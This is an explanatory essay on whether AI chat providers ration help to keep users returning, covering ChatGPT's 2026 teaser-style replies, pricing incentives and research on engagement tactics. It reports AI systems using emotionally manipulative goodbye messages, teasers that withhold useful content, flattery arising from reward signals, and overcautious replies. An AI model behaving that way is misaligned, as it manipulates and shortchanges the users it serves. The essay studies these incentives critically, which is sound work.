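# Would market competition stop AI providers from rationing help to keep users returning?

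## What does it mean for an AI service to ration help?

An AI service **rations help** when it gives a user less help than it could profitably give at the agreed price, or gives it later, in order to gain from further use. Providers of assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude earn money from monthly fees, usage charges or advertising, all of which can grow when users return more often. Some older trades are suspected of similar practices, such as printer makers that sell printers cheaply and charge a lot for ink, or garages whose customers can't tell which repairs their cars needed. Economists have modelled both cases, and competition ends the practice in some of these models but not in others, however many firms compete.

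Take an invented case. A user asks an assistant for cars that cost under $25,000, seat five and have room for a folded wheelchair. The reply lists five models, with a short reason for each, and closes with an offer: three other cars fit these needs even better, and the user can see them by asking. (The buyer is made up, but ChatGPT users complained of similar replies in March 2026, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts*.)

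If the model could have named the three better cars in its first reply, the service was **withholding**, which means leaving out useful content that it could have included. A user who ignores the offer shops with only the five weaker candidates and may miss a better car. A user who accepts gets all eight cars, but in two exchanges. This is **drip-feeding**, which means spreading help over several exchanges when it could have been given in one. It takes more of the user's time and, on some plans, more money.

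**Padding** means using or billing for more computation or text than the task needs. The service might name all eight cars at once but add a history of each manufacturer, or run far more computation than the list needs. The user gets complete help but pays too much for it.

A **usage cap** is an announced limit on use, which the provider sets because computing is costly. If the reply had stopped after five cars with a notice that the user's allowance would return in two hours, the user would again be three cars short, but because of a cap. Anthropic sets a limit that resets every five hours on most paid Claude plans, along with weekly limits, and reserves the right to adjust them "to manage capacity". Some caps leave users with a lesser service instead of none. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced a smaller model in April 2026 that ChatGPT switches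 to once users reach their limit on the main one. A cap set because of computing costs is not rationing, since the definition covers only help that the provider could profitably give at the agreed price. But if a provider set a limit far below what its costs required, in order to sell extra usage to those who hit it, that would be rationing.

### Telling rationing from conduct that looks like it

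Whether a provider is rationing help depends on its motive. It is rationing if it would have given fuller help at the same price had further use earned it nothing, whether through extra charges, extra advertisements or renewed subscriptions. It is padding if it would have used less computation or text had the excess earned it nothing.

Assistants often give a user less than a full answer without rationing help. A clarifying question adds an exchange, just as the teaser about the three cars does, but an assistant that asks whether the buyer would consider an electric car is asking for a fact that only the buyer can supply. ChatGPT's shopping research feature, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, asks such questions before it compiles a buyer's guide. A question becomes suspect when no reply to it would change the help the user gets.

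Some users prefer a short or fast answer. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that one of its models spent thinking on the standard setting, because it had found that users preferred quicker responses. OpenAI may also have wanted to save money, since less thinking costs the provider less. But a provider that earned nothing from return visits would have the same reason to cut costs, so doing this is a different fault from rationing, if it is a fault at all. The same update accidentally lowered the extended setting, which users choose for harder questions, so they got less help than OpenAI intended until it restored the setting on February 4.

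The offer of three better cars could also be a mistake. A language model composes its text as it goes and keeps no store of finished answers, so it can promise a better answer without having one. If the follow-up lists three worse cars, the service withheld nothing of value, but it did mislead the user into another exchange.

A tutor who gives a hint delays the answer on purpose, and a good tutor would do this even with no prospect of a second lesson. ChatGPT's study mode similarly takes students through a problem step by step. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) extends the idea to personal decisions, stating that ChatGPT should help a user think through a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend rather than answer it. One can find this paternalistic and still accept that the motive is not to keep users returning.

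Safety refusals also withhold content. Anthropic openly states in *Claude Fable 5.2* that it routes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from its Fable 5.2 model to less capable ones because it fears misuse. Real replies can mix several of these motives. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. One sample reply in it, about a very long arrow flight, offered only a safe version and then asked whether the user had a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery in mind. A user who wanted the calculation had to come back for it. The most likely cause is excessive caution, which annoys users but isn't meant to bring them back.

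Nobody outside a provider can observe what it would have done under other incentives, so the test often has to rely on indirect evidence: internal documents, differences between plans that reward further use and plans that do not, or how quickly a company removes the behaviour once it notices. Developers train a model partly by rewarding replies that people liked, so it could pick up teaser endings without any manager having asked for them. This is a mistake if staff failed to notice the teasers and would otherwise have removed them, but it is rationing if they noticed and kept them because the figures for return visits looked good, even though no one designed it.

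OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That is a reasonable interpretation, since people come back to a service that solves their problems, but they may also come back to one that has left a problem half solved.

### What an answer costs, and who pays for it

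Providers measure AI use in **tokens**. A token is a short word or part of one, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts it at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are what the model reads, including the user's request, and output tokens are what it generates. Many models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a task before answering. These don't appear in the answer, but OpenAI bills them as output. A short reply can therefore be expensive, and the user can't easily judge whether the task needed so much reasoning.

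Every token takes computation on expensive chips that the provider must buy or rent. An AI provider therefore pays something for each answer, and more for a longer one, while a news website can serve one more reader for almost nothing. According to the investor research site Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, though this includes spending beyond serving customers' requests.

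A **metered plan** passes this cost on by charging for use, usually per token. It is the usual arrangement for developers, whose software calls the model through a programming interface (an API). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, by the price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2. Some large organisations pay for ChatGPT itself in this way. Leaving aside a discount for input that the system has recently processed, the charge on OpenAI's rate card for these customers is:

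charge = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

We can estimate the cost of the car list using real prices and invented token counts. The request takes 80 tokens, each car takes another 80, and the model uses 2,000 reasoning tokens before every reply. One reply with all eight cars costs about 10.6 cents, of which 8 cents pay for reasoning that the user never sees. If the model lists only five cars at first, that reply costs about 9.7 cents. Listing the last three costs about 9.4 cents more, because the model has to read the conversation again and repeat its reasoning, so the full list costs about 19 cents. Metered use is Anthropic's main source of revenue, which a company filing quoted in Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026) describes as "primarily consumption-based".

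A **flat-fee plan** is a subscription whose price does not depend on use. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, and the more expensive Pro plans cost $100, $200 or $500, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The provider's income depends on how many people subscribe and on **retention**, the share of users who stay from one month to the next, while its costs depend on how much those users ask. A heavy user can easily cost more than the fee. The research firm SemiAnalysis bought subscriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran demanding tasks until it hit the weekly limits. By its estimate, OpenAI began to lose money on a Plus subscriber who used more than about 11.4 per cent of the allowance, and Anthropic broke even on its Pro plan at about 20 per cent, as 科技刀哥 reported in *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (2026). The study is also the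 source of the often-repeated figure of $14,000 for a fully used $200 plan, cited in TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). That is what the same use would have cost at metered list prices, and the provider's own cost is presumably lower.

A single subscription can combine the two kinds of plan. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* says that Claude subscribers who reach their cap can choose to continue with prepaid credits at the metered rate. Each further question therefore costs the provider money until the subscriber reaches the cap, and brings in money after that.

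An **ad-funded tier** offers free or cheap access funded by advertisements shown during use. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, on its free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. They appear below replies, so each additional exchange gives the company another place to put one. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) committed the company to keeping answers independent of advertisers and to not optimising for time spent in the product. Users cannot check these promises about intent by reading their answers. Free users may switch the advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, as OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains. A usage cap based on cost should work this way, with the allowance shrinking when the revenue that paid for it disappears.

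### Competitive markets, and users who do not see the shortfall

Economists call a market competitive when many sellers offer similar products, new sellers can enter, and buyers can compare offers and switch freely. A seller who charges well above cost then loses customers to one who charges less. In the textbook case, price falls towards marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, and sellers earn only enough to stay in business. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, applies this reasoning to AI models, whose price for a given level of ability has dropped steeply. The market for the most capable models has only a few large sellers, so it fits the textbook case loosely at best.

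A provider can have thin profits without giving its users good value. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, but that doesn't rule out gains from rationing. Low profits show only that the seller isn't keeping the money. It may have spent the money on research or expensive chips, or given it up in a price war over the part of the offer that buyers can see.

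A second example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Complete help costs a provider $20 per user per month, and competition has brought the fee down to $20. Every provider then starts answering in instalments. The typical user runs through the monthly allowance and buys $6 of extra usage, which costs the provider $1 to supply. To compete for the extra $5 of profit per user, providers cut the subscription fee to $15. Each provider now collects $21 per user, spends $21 and earns nothing, just as before, so profits alone would not reveal the change. The user pays $1 more for the same help and loses time in needless exchanges.

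A rival could still offer complete help for $20, but it would look $5 more expensive to anyone who compared only the fees, so it matters how many people do that. In economics, a **naive user** does not foresee a hidden cost or shortfall when choosing a service. Intelligent people can be naive in this sense, because someone who has never used an assistant has no reason to expect help in instalments. This is particularly likely if providers practise shrouding, which means hiding a price or quality feature that they could easily disclose. A **savvy user** foresees the shortfall and can avoid it with some effort. AI Productivity recommends asking in the first message for a complete list that needs no follow-up. In the illustration, that habit would save up to $6 a month, so a savvy user will adopt it only if the saving outweighs the trouble of writing such instructions and checking that they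 worked.

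## Have AI services been holding answers back?

The clearest public case is ChatGPT in March 2026, when many of its replies ended by hinting at something better than the answer just given. OpenAI announced a fix nine days after users compared examples on Reddit. It is less clear whether the answers were incomplete, or whether anyone at OpenAI wanted users to come back for more.

### From offers to teasers

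Journalists were already writing about "chatbait" in 2025. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* describes chatbots ending their answers with questions that offer to write a shorter summary, draft a reply the user can send, or check back the next day. The article attributed these offers to developers wanting longer conversations, which bring training data and better retention figures, but gave no evidence from inside a company. A chatbot can make such offers without withholding anything. Someone who asks how to word a difficult email hasn't asked for a finished draft, but may be glad of one. A teaser is different because it implies that the answer left out something the user wanted.

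On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. The announcement compared sample replies from the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, and some from both had endings of this kind. In one sample, the user asked what the winter's biggest baseball signing was and why it mattered for the sport's long-term outlook. The older model closed by offering to explain whether the deal "improves long-term competitive balance or quietly undermines it", which is part of what the user had asked. The newer one offered to explain why the off-season had felt quiet, which it called "an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". OpenAI presented the newer reply as the better one and did not comment on either ending. The habit therefore predates GPT-5.3 Instant, and the staff who chose the samples either overlooked it or saw nothing wrong with it.

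The Reddit thread dates from 7 March, two days after OpenAI had also released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It included the complaint about the car list. According to AI Productivity, ChatGPT's reply described one of the three better cars as "truly underrated". MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* gives other examples. A reply about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin it. Another offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that took three minutes. Some users said the promised information never came or did not exist. Within two days, users had posted several guides to switching the teasers off. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment.

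OpenAI addressed the matter in one sentence on 16 March. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI had used "If you want…" in sample answers it published thirteen days earlier. It did not explain the cause and promised only a change of wording. It could keep that promise with a model that no longer mentioned the three better cars but still left them off the list. The note covers only GPT-5.3 Instant, although other reports, summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*, suggested that OpenAI was making similar changes to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

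Teasers do not come up again in OpenAI's model release notes up to August 2026, but milder forms of the habit persisted. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model on 5 May, OpenAI wrote that it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", which implies that its predecessor still asked too many. After GPT-5.6 came out in July, a high school teacher who subscribes to ChatGPT Plus posted a complaint titled *Serious Report* on OpenAI's forum, saying that replies kept ending with two or three suggested next steps. This happened even though the teacher had repeatedly forbidden it in the settings, and even in a conversation about how to stop it. Another user reported the same problem. This is thin evidence, and it concerns unwanted offers rather than teasers.

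### What researchers have measured

The best evidence that teasers work comes from companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how five popular apps (PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai and Replika) responded when a user said goodbye, because at that moment the user clearly wants to leave. Nearly 40 per cent of the time, the app replied with an emotionally manipulative message. People who received one stayed much longer than they otherwise would have, and sent more and longer messages. Karpas (2026) interviewed De Freitas about the results in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*.

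Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you") or implied that the user needed permission to leave. These prolonged the conversation, but users often noticed the pressure and resisted it. The most effective messages suggested that the user would miss something, because the chatbot had one more thing to say or a selfie to show. People were bad at recognising this as manipulation. When users were asked why they had kept chatting, those who had stayed longer did not report more enjoyment.

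A chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell a departing user exploits the same curiosity as one that says it can name three even better cars. The survey result also weakens the defence that people who keep chatting must be benefiting from it. However, people open a companion app for the conversation itself, and a selfie is not help they asked for. Someone with a practical question may lose patience sooner, as the Reddit thread suggests. The results also cover only the length of a single conversation, so they don't show whether a user who stays ten minutes longer today will come back next week.

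A long conversation can be a bad sign in other ways. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is only a correlation, but a developer who rewarded long conversations could easily end up rewarding flirtation.

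Other researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, an early benchmark for manipulative behaviour, in 2025. It used synthetic prompts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EUDAIMONIA* that such prompts may not reflect how people talk to chatbots, so they selected 969 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Two thirds of these messages were rewritten to make bad behaviour easier to observe. The researchers then checked the replies of 26 models against nine rules. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", which they define as any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for.

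The best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, broke a rule in 13.8 per cent of the checks, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen did so in about 60 per cent. The lowest rate in April 2026 was 27.2 per cent, so the leading models improved considerably in five months. These rates cover all nine rules, and the rule on engagement hooks was not among the three that models broke most often, which concerned hiding that one is an AI, posing as a replacement for human company, and flattery. The rates also do not show how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour, because Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had already provoked it in an older model. They concentrated on casual conversation, whereas the March complaints were mostly about practical questions.

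### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention. In its August 2025 statement, it said that it does not measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions the same day. OpenAI repeated the point about time spent in its advertising principles of January 2026. Two days before the Reddit thread, it was promoting GPT-5.4 Thinking as a model that needed "less back and forth".

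OpenAI does track whether users return, and it has a case for this. It argues that its goals are the same as its users', because people whom ChatGPT has helped will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term. Return visits also cover a longer period than a rating of a single reply. In spring 2025, OpenAI learned how misleading such ratings can be when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. It withdrew the update and promised to measure usefulness over the long term, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment.

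A teaser gets the user to send another message straight away, which increases time spent, a measure OpenAI says it does not pursue. It increases return visits only if the user also comes back on another day, despite any annoyance.

Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher who worked partly on how the company priced its models, does not trust it to keep its promises. She resigned in February 2026 after two years there, in the week that OpenAI began testing advertisements. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, she wrote that advertising is not unethical in itself and that the first advertisements would probably follow OpenAI's principles. She worried about later ones because she expected the advertising business to give OpenAI strong reasons to break its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, which promised its users a vote on policy changes but later abolished the votes under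 pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement.

Hitzig also suspected that the erosion had already begun. By her account, the principles forbid OpenAI to maximise engagement solely for advertising revenue. But she cited reports that the company was optimising for daily active users (the number of people who use the product on a given day), probably by making the model more flattering. OpenAI openly says that it tracks daily returns. The dispute is over whether it treats the figure as one sign among several that people find ChatGPT useful, or uses it to decide which version of ChatGPT to release. Hitzig gave no inside evidence that OpenAI chooses versions this way, and her complaint was about flattery, not incomplete answers.

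### Why the teasers appeared

Someone at OpenAI may have asked for the teasers. Training may have produced them by accident. Or OpenAI may have tested several versions of ChatGPT on its users and kept one with teasers because more people came back to it.

Training has accidentally made a model flatter users before. OpenAI traced the overly agreeable update of 2025 to a new reward signal, a score that steers a model in training towards some replies and away from others. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI found this signal had weakened others that had limited flattery. Teasers could have arisen in the same way if raters mistook a lively closing line for helpfulness.

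However, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by someone about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that teasers probably come from the system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Without a system prompt, the author asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", which had often drawn teasers on ChatGPT's website. None of the 450 replies contained one. The author then asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a wider range of questions and found no teasers in 864 replies. On the website, the author could still get a teaser about raking on 16 March but not on 17 March, which matches the date of OpenAI's release note.

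If training alone had caused the teasers, some should have appeared in these runs. There were none in 450, so the true rate under those conditions is very probably below 1 per cent. The author adds that several models seem to have started and stopped using teasers at the same time, as one would expect if they shared instructions, but calls this speculative because it relies on the dates of complaints on Twitter. OpenAI does adjust ChatGPT's manner through system prompts, and did so for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January. The test would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had already corrected the models themselves before the author ran it.

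The same data suggest that training played some part. Even without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 70.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 19 per cent for GPT-5.3 and 6.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models already tended to offer extra work, and a new instruction may have turned those offers into teasers.

People write system prompts, so this evidence makes it more plausible that the clickbait was deliberate. But staff could have asked for a natural way to continue the conversation and got clickbait they didn't want. The quick fix fits that explanation, but it fits a deliberate choice equally well if the complaints were hurting OpenAI more than the extra messages helped it.

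OpenAI also had a reason to want more use. According to figures cited by MediaCat UK, 80 per cent of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. MediaCat UK suggested that the teasers might have spread without any plan, if people in testing asked more follow-up questions after seeing them. Companies often run such tests by giving two versions of a product to two random groups of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people get complete answers and 3,000 of them return the next day. Another 10,000 get answers with teasers and 3,200 return, the extra 200 to collect what the answer left out. A team that sees only the totals will conclude that the version with teasers is more useful. OpenAI has described "ongoing experiments" on how long ChatGPT's models should think, but it has not disclosed whether an experiment like the one above shaped the teasers.

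OpenAI's records could settle whether the teasers were deliberate. If the system prompt in use before 16 March included an instruction to arouse curiosity or save something for later, they were. If the instruction was only to offer a helpful next step, it would matter whether OpenAI tested that wording and whether it kept it because more people came back. If the prompt had no instruction about follow-ups, the teasers probably came from training, and comparing the scores given there to replies with and without teasers should show this.

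Outsiders can compare the same model on plans where the provider earns more from further use and plans where it doesn't. The rake test is a small start. It used the models outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI normally charges by the token, and found no teasers even though longer conversations would have earned OpenAI more. This counts somewhat against a general policy of stretching out conversations whenever that earns more, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT, where OpenAI writes the instructions itself.

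### Omissions without a teaser

Users can more easily complain about a fault they can see. They can tell from a teaser that something may be missing, but not from a reply that lists five cars and stops. OpenAI took 25 days to reverse its accidental cut to ChatGPT's extended thinking setting in January 2026, while nine days passed between the Reddit thread and the note about teasers. The comparison is rough because the teasers had started before the thread.

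Dropping the teasers but keeping the omissions may not help a provider, because a buyer who never hears of the other three cars has no reason to ask for them. A silent omission brings users back only if they find out that their problem isn't solved and then return to the same assistant rather than try another.

Detecting such omissions requires comparing what a service gave with what it could have given, which none of the studies above did. A judge who reads only the reply can recognise a hook but can't tell whether a car was left out. If the reply includes a teaser, a researcher can accept the offer and check whether the three extra cars suit the buyer better. If it doesn't, the researcher could put the question to the same model twice, once as an ordinary user would and once with a request for everything useful in a single reply. Experts would then rate both replies without knowing which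 was which. Computation would have to be the same for both, since a request for everything may also lengthen the model's reasoning. If the second list were merely longer, the first might reflect a reasonable preference for short answers, but that preference would not explain why the best cars appeared only on the second list.

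## Under which pricing plans does holding back raise profit?

Holding back pays if the extra visits earn a provider more than it loses from users who leave in annoyance. That depends largely on how users pay, as a simple formula can show. The formula is an illustration, and the numbers used with it are invented:

profit per user over time = (F + m × s) ÷ (1 − r)

Here F is the monthly fee and s is the number of sessions a month, where a session is one visit to the assistant. The profit or loss on each session, m, is the revenue from usage charges or advertisements minus the cost of the computation. The share of users who stay from one month to the next is r. The first bracket is the provider's profit from the user in one month, and 1 ÷ (1 − r) is the number of months an average user stays. If 95 per cent of users stay each month, the average user stays for 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, months.

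Drip-feeding raises s, because users return for what the first answer left out. It usually lowers r, because some of them get fed up and leave. Suppose it raises sessions from 40 to 60 a month and lowers retention from 95 to 93 per cent, so the average user stays for about 14 months instead of 20.

| Plan | Monthly fee (F) | Profit per session (m) | Profit per user with complete answers | Profit per user with drip-feeding |
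|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered | $0 | $0.10 | $80 | about $86 |
| Ad-funded | $0 | $0.02 | $16 | about $17 |
| Flat fee | $20 | −$0.10 | $320 | $200 |

On the metered plan, holding back raises monthly profit from $4 to $6, which more than makes up for users leaving sooner. An ad-funded session earns a fifth as much as a metered one, so the gain is smaller, but holding back still raises profit. On the flat-fee plan, each extra session costs the provider 10 cents and brings in no revenue, so monthly profit falls from $16 to $14, and users also leave sooner. Even if they stayed just as long, holding back would reduce the provider's profit by $40 per user.

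The starting values are realistic. According to the investment data firm PitchBook (2026), 41 per cent of OpenAI's subscribers leave within a year, which implies monthly retention of about 95.7 per cent. At OpenAI's list price, 10 cents buys 10,000 output tokens from GPT-6 Sol, the main model on its paid plans, though the company's own cost is presumably lower. The effects of drip-feeding (20 more sessions and two points less retention) are guesses.

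The result for the metered plan is sensitive to the second guess. If retention fell to 92.5 per cent instead of 93, the provider would earn $6 ÷ 0.075, or $80, the same as with complete answers. At 90 per cent it would earn only $60. When there is no fee, drip-feeding raises profit if sessions grow by a larger proportion than monthly departures, whatever the profit per session. Here sessions grow by half, so departures can also grow by half, from 5 to 7.5 per cent of users, before drip-feeding lowers profit.

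Users who notice the shortfall and know of a better service will leave, and if enough of them do, holding back no longer raises profit. But they have little reason to leave if every rival holds back too. The formula also leaves out new customers, and a service with a reputation for incomplete answers would attract fewer of them.

### Why a flat fee tempts providers to economise

A flat-fee provider earns more when users need fewer sessions to solve a problem. In the illustration, if better answers cut sessions from 40 to 30 a month, its profit would rise from $320 to $340. The main exception is a subscriber who would cancel once the problem was solved.

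The provider gains more, however, by spending less on each session. If cheaper answers halved the cost of a session to 5 cents and the number of sessions stayed at 40, it would earn $360, and it would still gain as long as retention stayed above about 94.4 per cent. The car buyer might then get five cars instead of eight, as under drip-feeding, but the provider would be economising rather than rationing, because it hopes the buyer won't ask for the other three.

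OpenAI has good reason to cut costs. Its cost of revenue, roughly what it spends on serving customers, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. A provider can reduce this cost by giving shorter answers, using cheaper models or tightening usage caps, and OpenAI's recent changes include possible examples of each.

In August 2026 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol, then the model for Plus and Pro subscribers, to give "more focused answers", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Shorter replies cost less, but they can also be better, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI was saving money at users' expense. In September it moved voice conversations on its $8 Go plan from its full voice model to a smaller one, which is harder to explain as an improvement.

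The $200 Pro plan is the clearest example. In late September OpenAI lowered the usage allowance for new subscribers but kept the price, and it scheduled the same cut for existing subscribers after 29 October. OpenAI attributed the cut to its "increasingly efficient models". That would be fair if the same work now used less of the allowance, but subscribers would have trouble checking this. OpenAI's page on the Pro plans had earlier promised limits 20 times those of Plus, but the version announcing the cut gave no multiple and referred readers to the pricing page.

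A flat fee also makes some complaints about ChatGPT puzzling. The teacher who could not stop the follow-up offers in July subscribed to Plus, where every extra exchange costs OpenAI money. Perhaps a provider that uses the same model on all its plans can't easily prolong conversations for free users without prolonging them for subscribers too. GPT-5.5 Instant was the default model for everyone until August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. Free and paying users now have different models, so OpenAI could train the models to behave differently.

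### What providers charge in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a free tier, a plan at about $20 a month and others at $100 or more. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's price list and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. Anthropic's plan prices come from AI Toolbox, a third-party site.

| | Free and cheap plans | About $20 a month | $100 a month or more | At the limit |
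|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Free, and Go at $8: GPT-5.6 Luna, with advertisements in many countries | Plus, $20: GPT-6 Sol | Pro, $100, $200 or $500: adds GPT-6 Pro | Another model or a wait; paid credits for some tools |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Free: Sonnet and Haiku | Pro, $20: adds Opus; Fable only with paid credits | Max, $100, and Ultra, $200: Fable for up to half the weekly limit | A wait, or paid credits |
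| Gemini (Google) | Free: Flash-Lite; Plus, $4.99: adds Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Pro, $19.99: adds Gemini 4 Argon | Ultra, $99.99 or $199.99: adds Gemini 4 Carbon | Flash-Lite, or paid credits |

Free and Go users of ChatGPT can send unlimited everyday text messages, but file uploads, image creation and some other tools have limits. Paying subscribers have limits on the more capable models. For example, when subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting. OpenAI announces this rule, but a user who doesn't notice the switch could mistake a weaker answer for the best available.

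Since May 2026, Google has measured Gemini use by the computation each request needs, which depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Once the allowance runs out, the app switches to a smaller model, as ARY News' *How Google Gemini new compute limits affect heavy AI users* explains. AI Pro subscribers also lost the credits that came with their plan, according to T3's *Google's huge Gemini changes just kicked in*. They complained, and Quartz (2026) reported before the end of the month that Google was loosening the limits, for instance by no longer counting failed requests.

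In July, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour usage limits for Plus, Business and Pro users, Android Authority reported. On 25 August it restored them for Plus subscribers using Codex, its coding tool, and ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer office tasks. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs both products, said restoring the limits would help OpenAI manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority. He added that casual users often exceeded their weekly limit by accident and were then confused. One would expect such changes if computing capacity determined the limits, but a provider that wanted to sell more credits could give the same explanation.

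### How paid extras and upgrades bring the motive back

Paid credits turn a flat-fee plan into a mixed one. If the flat-fee subscriber from the illustration has a cap of 40 sessions a month, the first 40 still cost the provider 10 cents each, but the 20 that drip-feeding adds now earn a profit. Drip-feeding also leads more subscribers to cancel, which puts the $20 fee at risk. If retention falls to 93 per cent as before, drip-feeding raises profit only when each extra session earns more than 32 cents.

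An ordinary chat would rarely earn that much, but a larger task might. Judging by OpenAI's credit and dollar prices for the same models, one credit costs about 4 cents. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* estimates that a message typically uses 5 to 20 credits in its spreadsheet tool and 10 to 50 in its slide tool. A message therefore brings in about 20 cents to $2, only part of which is profit.

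The motive applies only to subscribers near their cap. Someone who uses a tenth of the allowance will probably never buy credits, so holding back help from that person only costs the provider money. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, providers also lose the most on heavy users under the flat fee, so they have more reason to get those users to pay for extra usage.

The incentive to hold back can change within one subscription. OpenAI's credits pay for Codex, ChatGPT Work and the tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but not for ordinary chat. A Plus subscriber is therefore on a flat fee when asking ChatGPT about cars but on a mixed plan when writing software with Codex. Anthropic's credits cover both chat and coding. Its $20 subscribers can use Fable, its most capable model, only with credits, so they pay by the token from their first question to it.

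Drip-feeding also uses up an allowance faster than the extra messages alone would, because the model reprocesses the conversation before each reply. Google counts chat length toward its usage limits, and Anthropic warns that long chats make users reach their limit sooner. Padding has the same effect and is harder for users to notice.

Some of the providers' rules would help an exploitative company, while others would hinder it. OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT Work and Codex can start spending a user's credits automatically once the allowance runs out, even if the user has saved an instruction to ask first. Anthropic shows a notice when credits take over and lets users set a monthly spending limit. It also advises them to save money by choosing cheaper models and starting new chats for new topics. A company trying to sell as many credits as possible probably wouldn't give that advice,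 although few users may read it.

Free tiers restore the motive to hold back, this time because they sell upgrades. In the illustration, a free user is worth $16 to the provider and a subscriber $320. If one extra session in a thousand leads to an upgrade, upgrades bring in about 30 cents per extra session, far more than the 2 cents from advertising. But incomplete answers are a risky way to sell a subscription, since users may assume that the paid version has the same fault. An announced limit makes the benefit of paying much clearer.

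OpenAI relies on announced limits. Free users who run out of image creations, for example, may see an offer to upgrade. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that users may also see an offer when a conversation has grown too long for the model to continue. They can start a new chat for free or upgrade to continue the old one. Needless exchanges make a conversation reach that limit sooner, which gives OpenAI a small reason to prolong free conversations, apart from advertising.

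### How much ChatGPT earns from advertising

ChatGPT's advertisements launched on 9 February 2026, and less than two months later they were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By 31 August the rate was $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported tens of thousands of advertisers and more than 40 countries. Later in the autumn, the company had over 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

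Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is less than $1 for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. PitchBook estimated that ChatGPT's 910 million non-paying users cost OpenAI about $2.9 billion, or roughly $3.20 each, apparently per year. On these figures, advertising covered about a third of the cost of the free tier, so m was probably still negative for the average free user. Rationing help to keep that user returning would have lost money unless it led to an upgrade.

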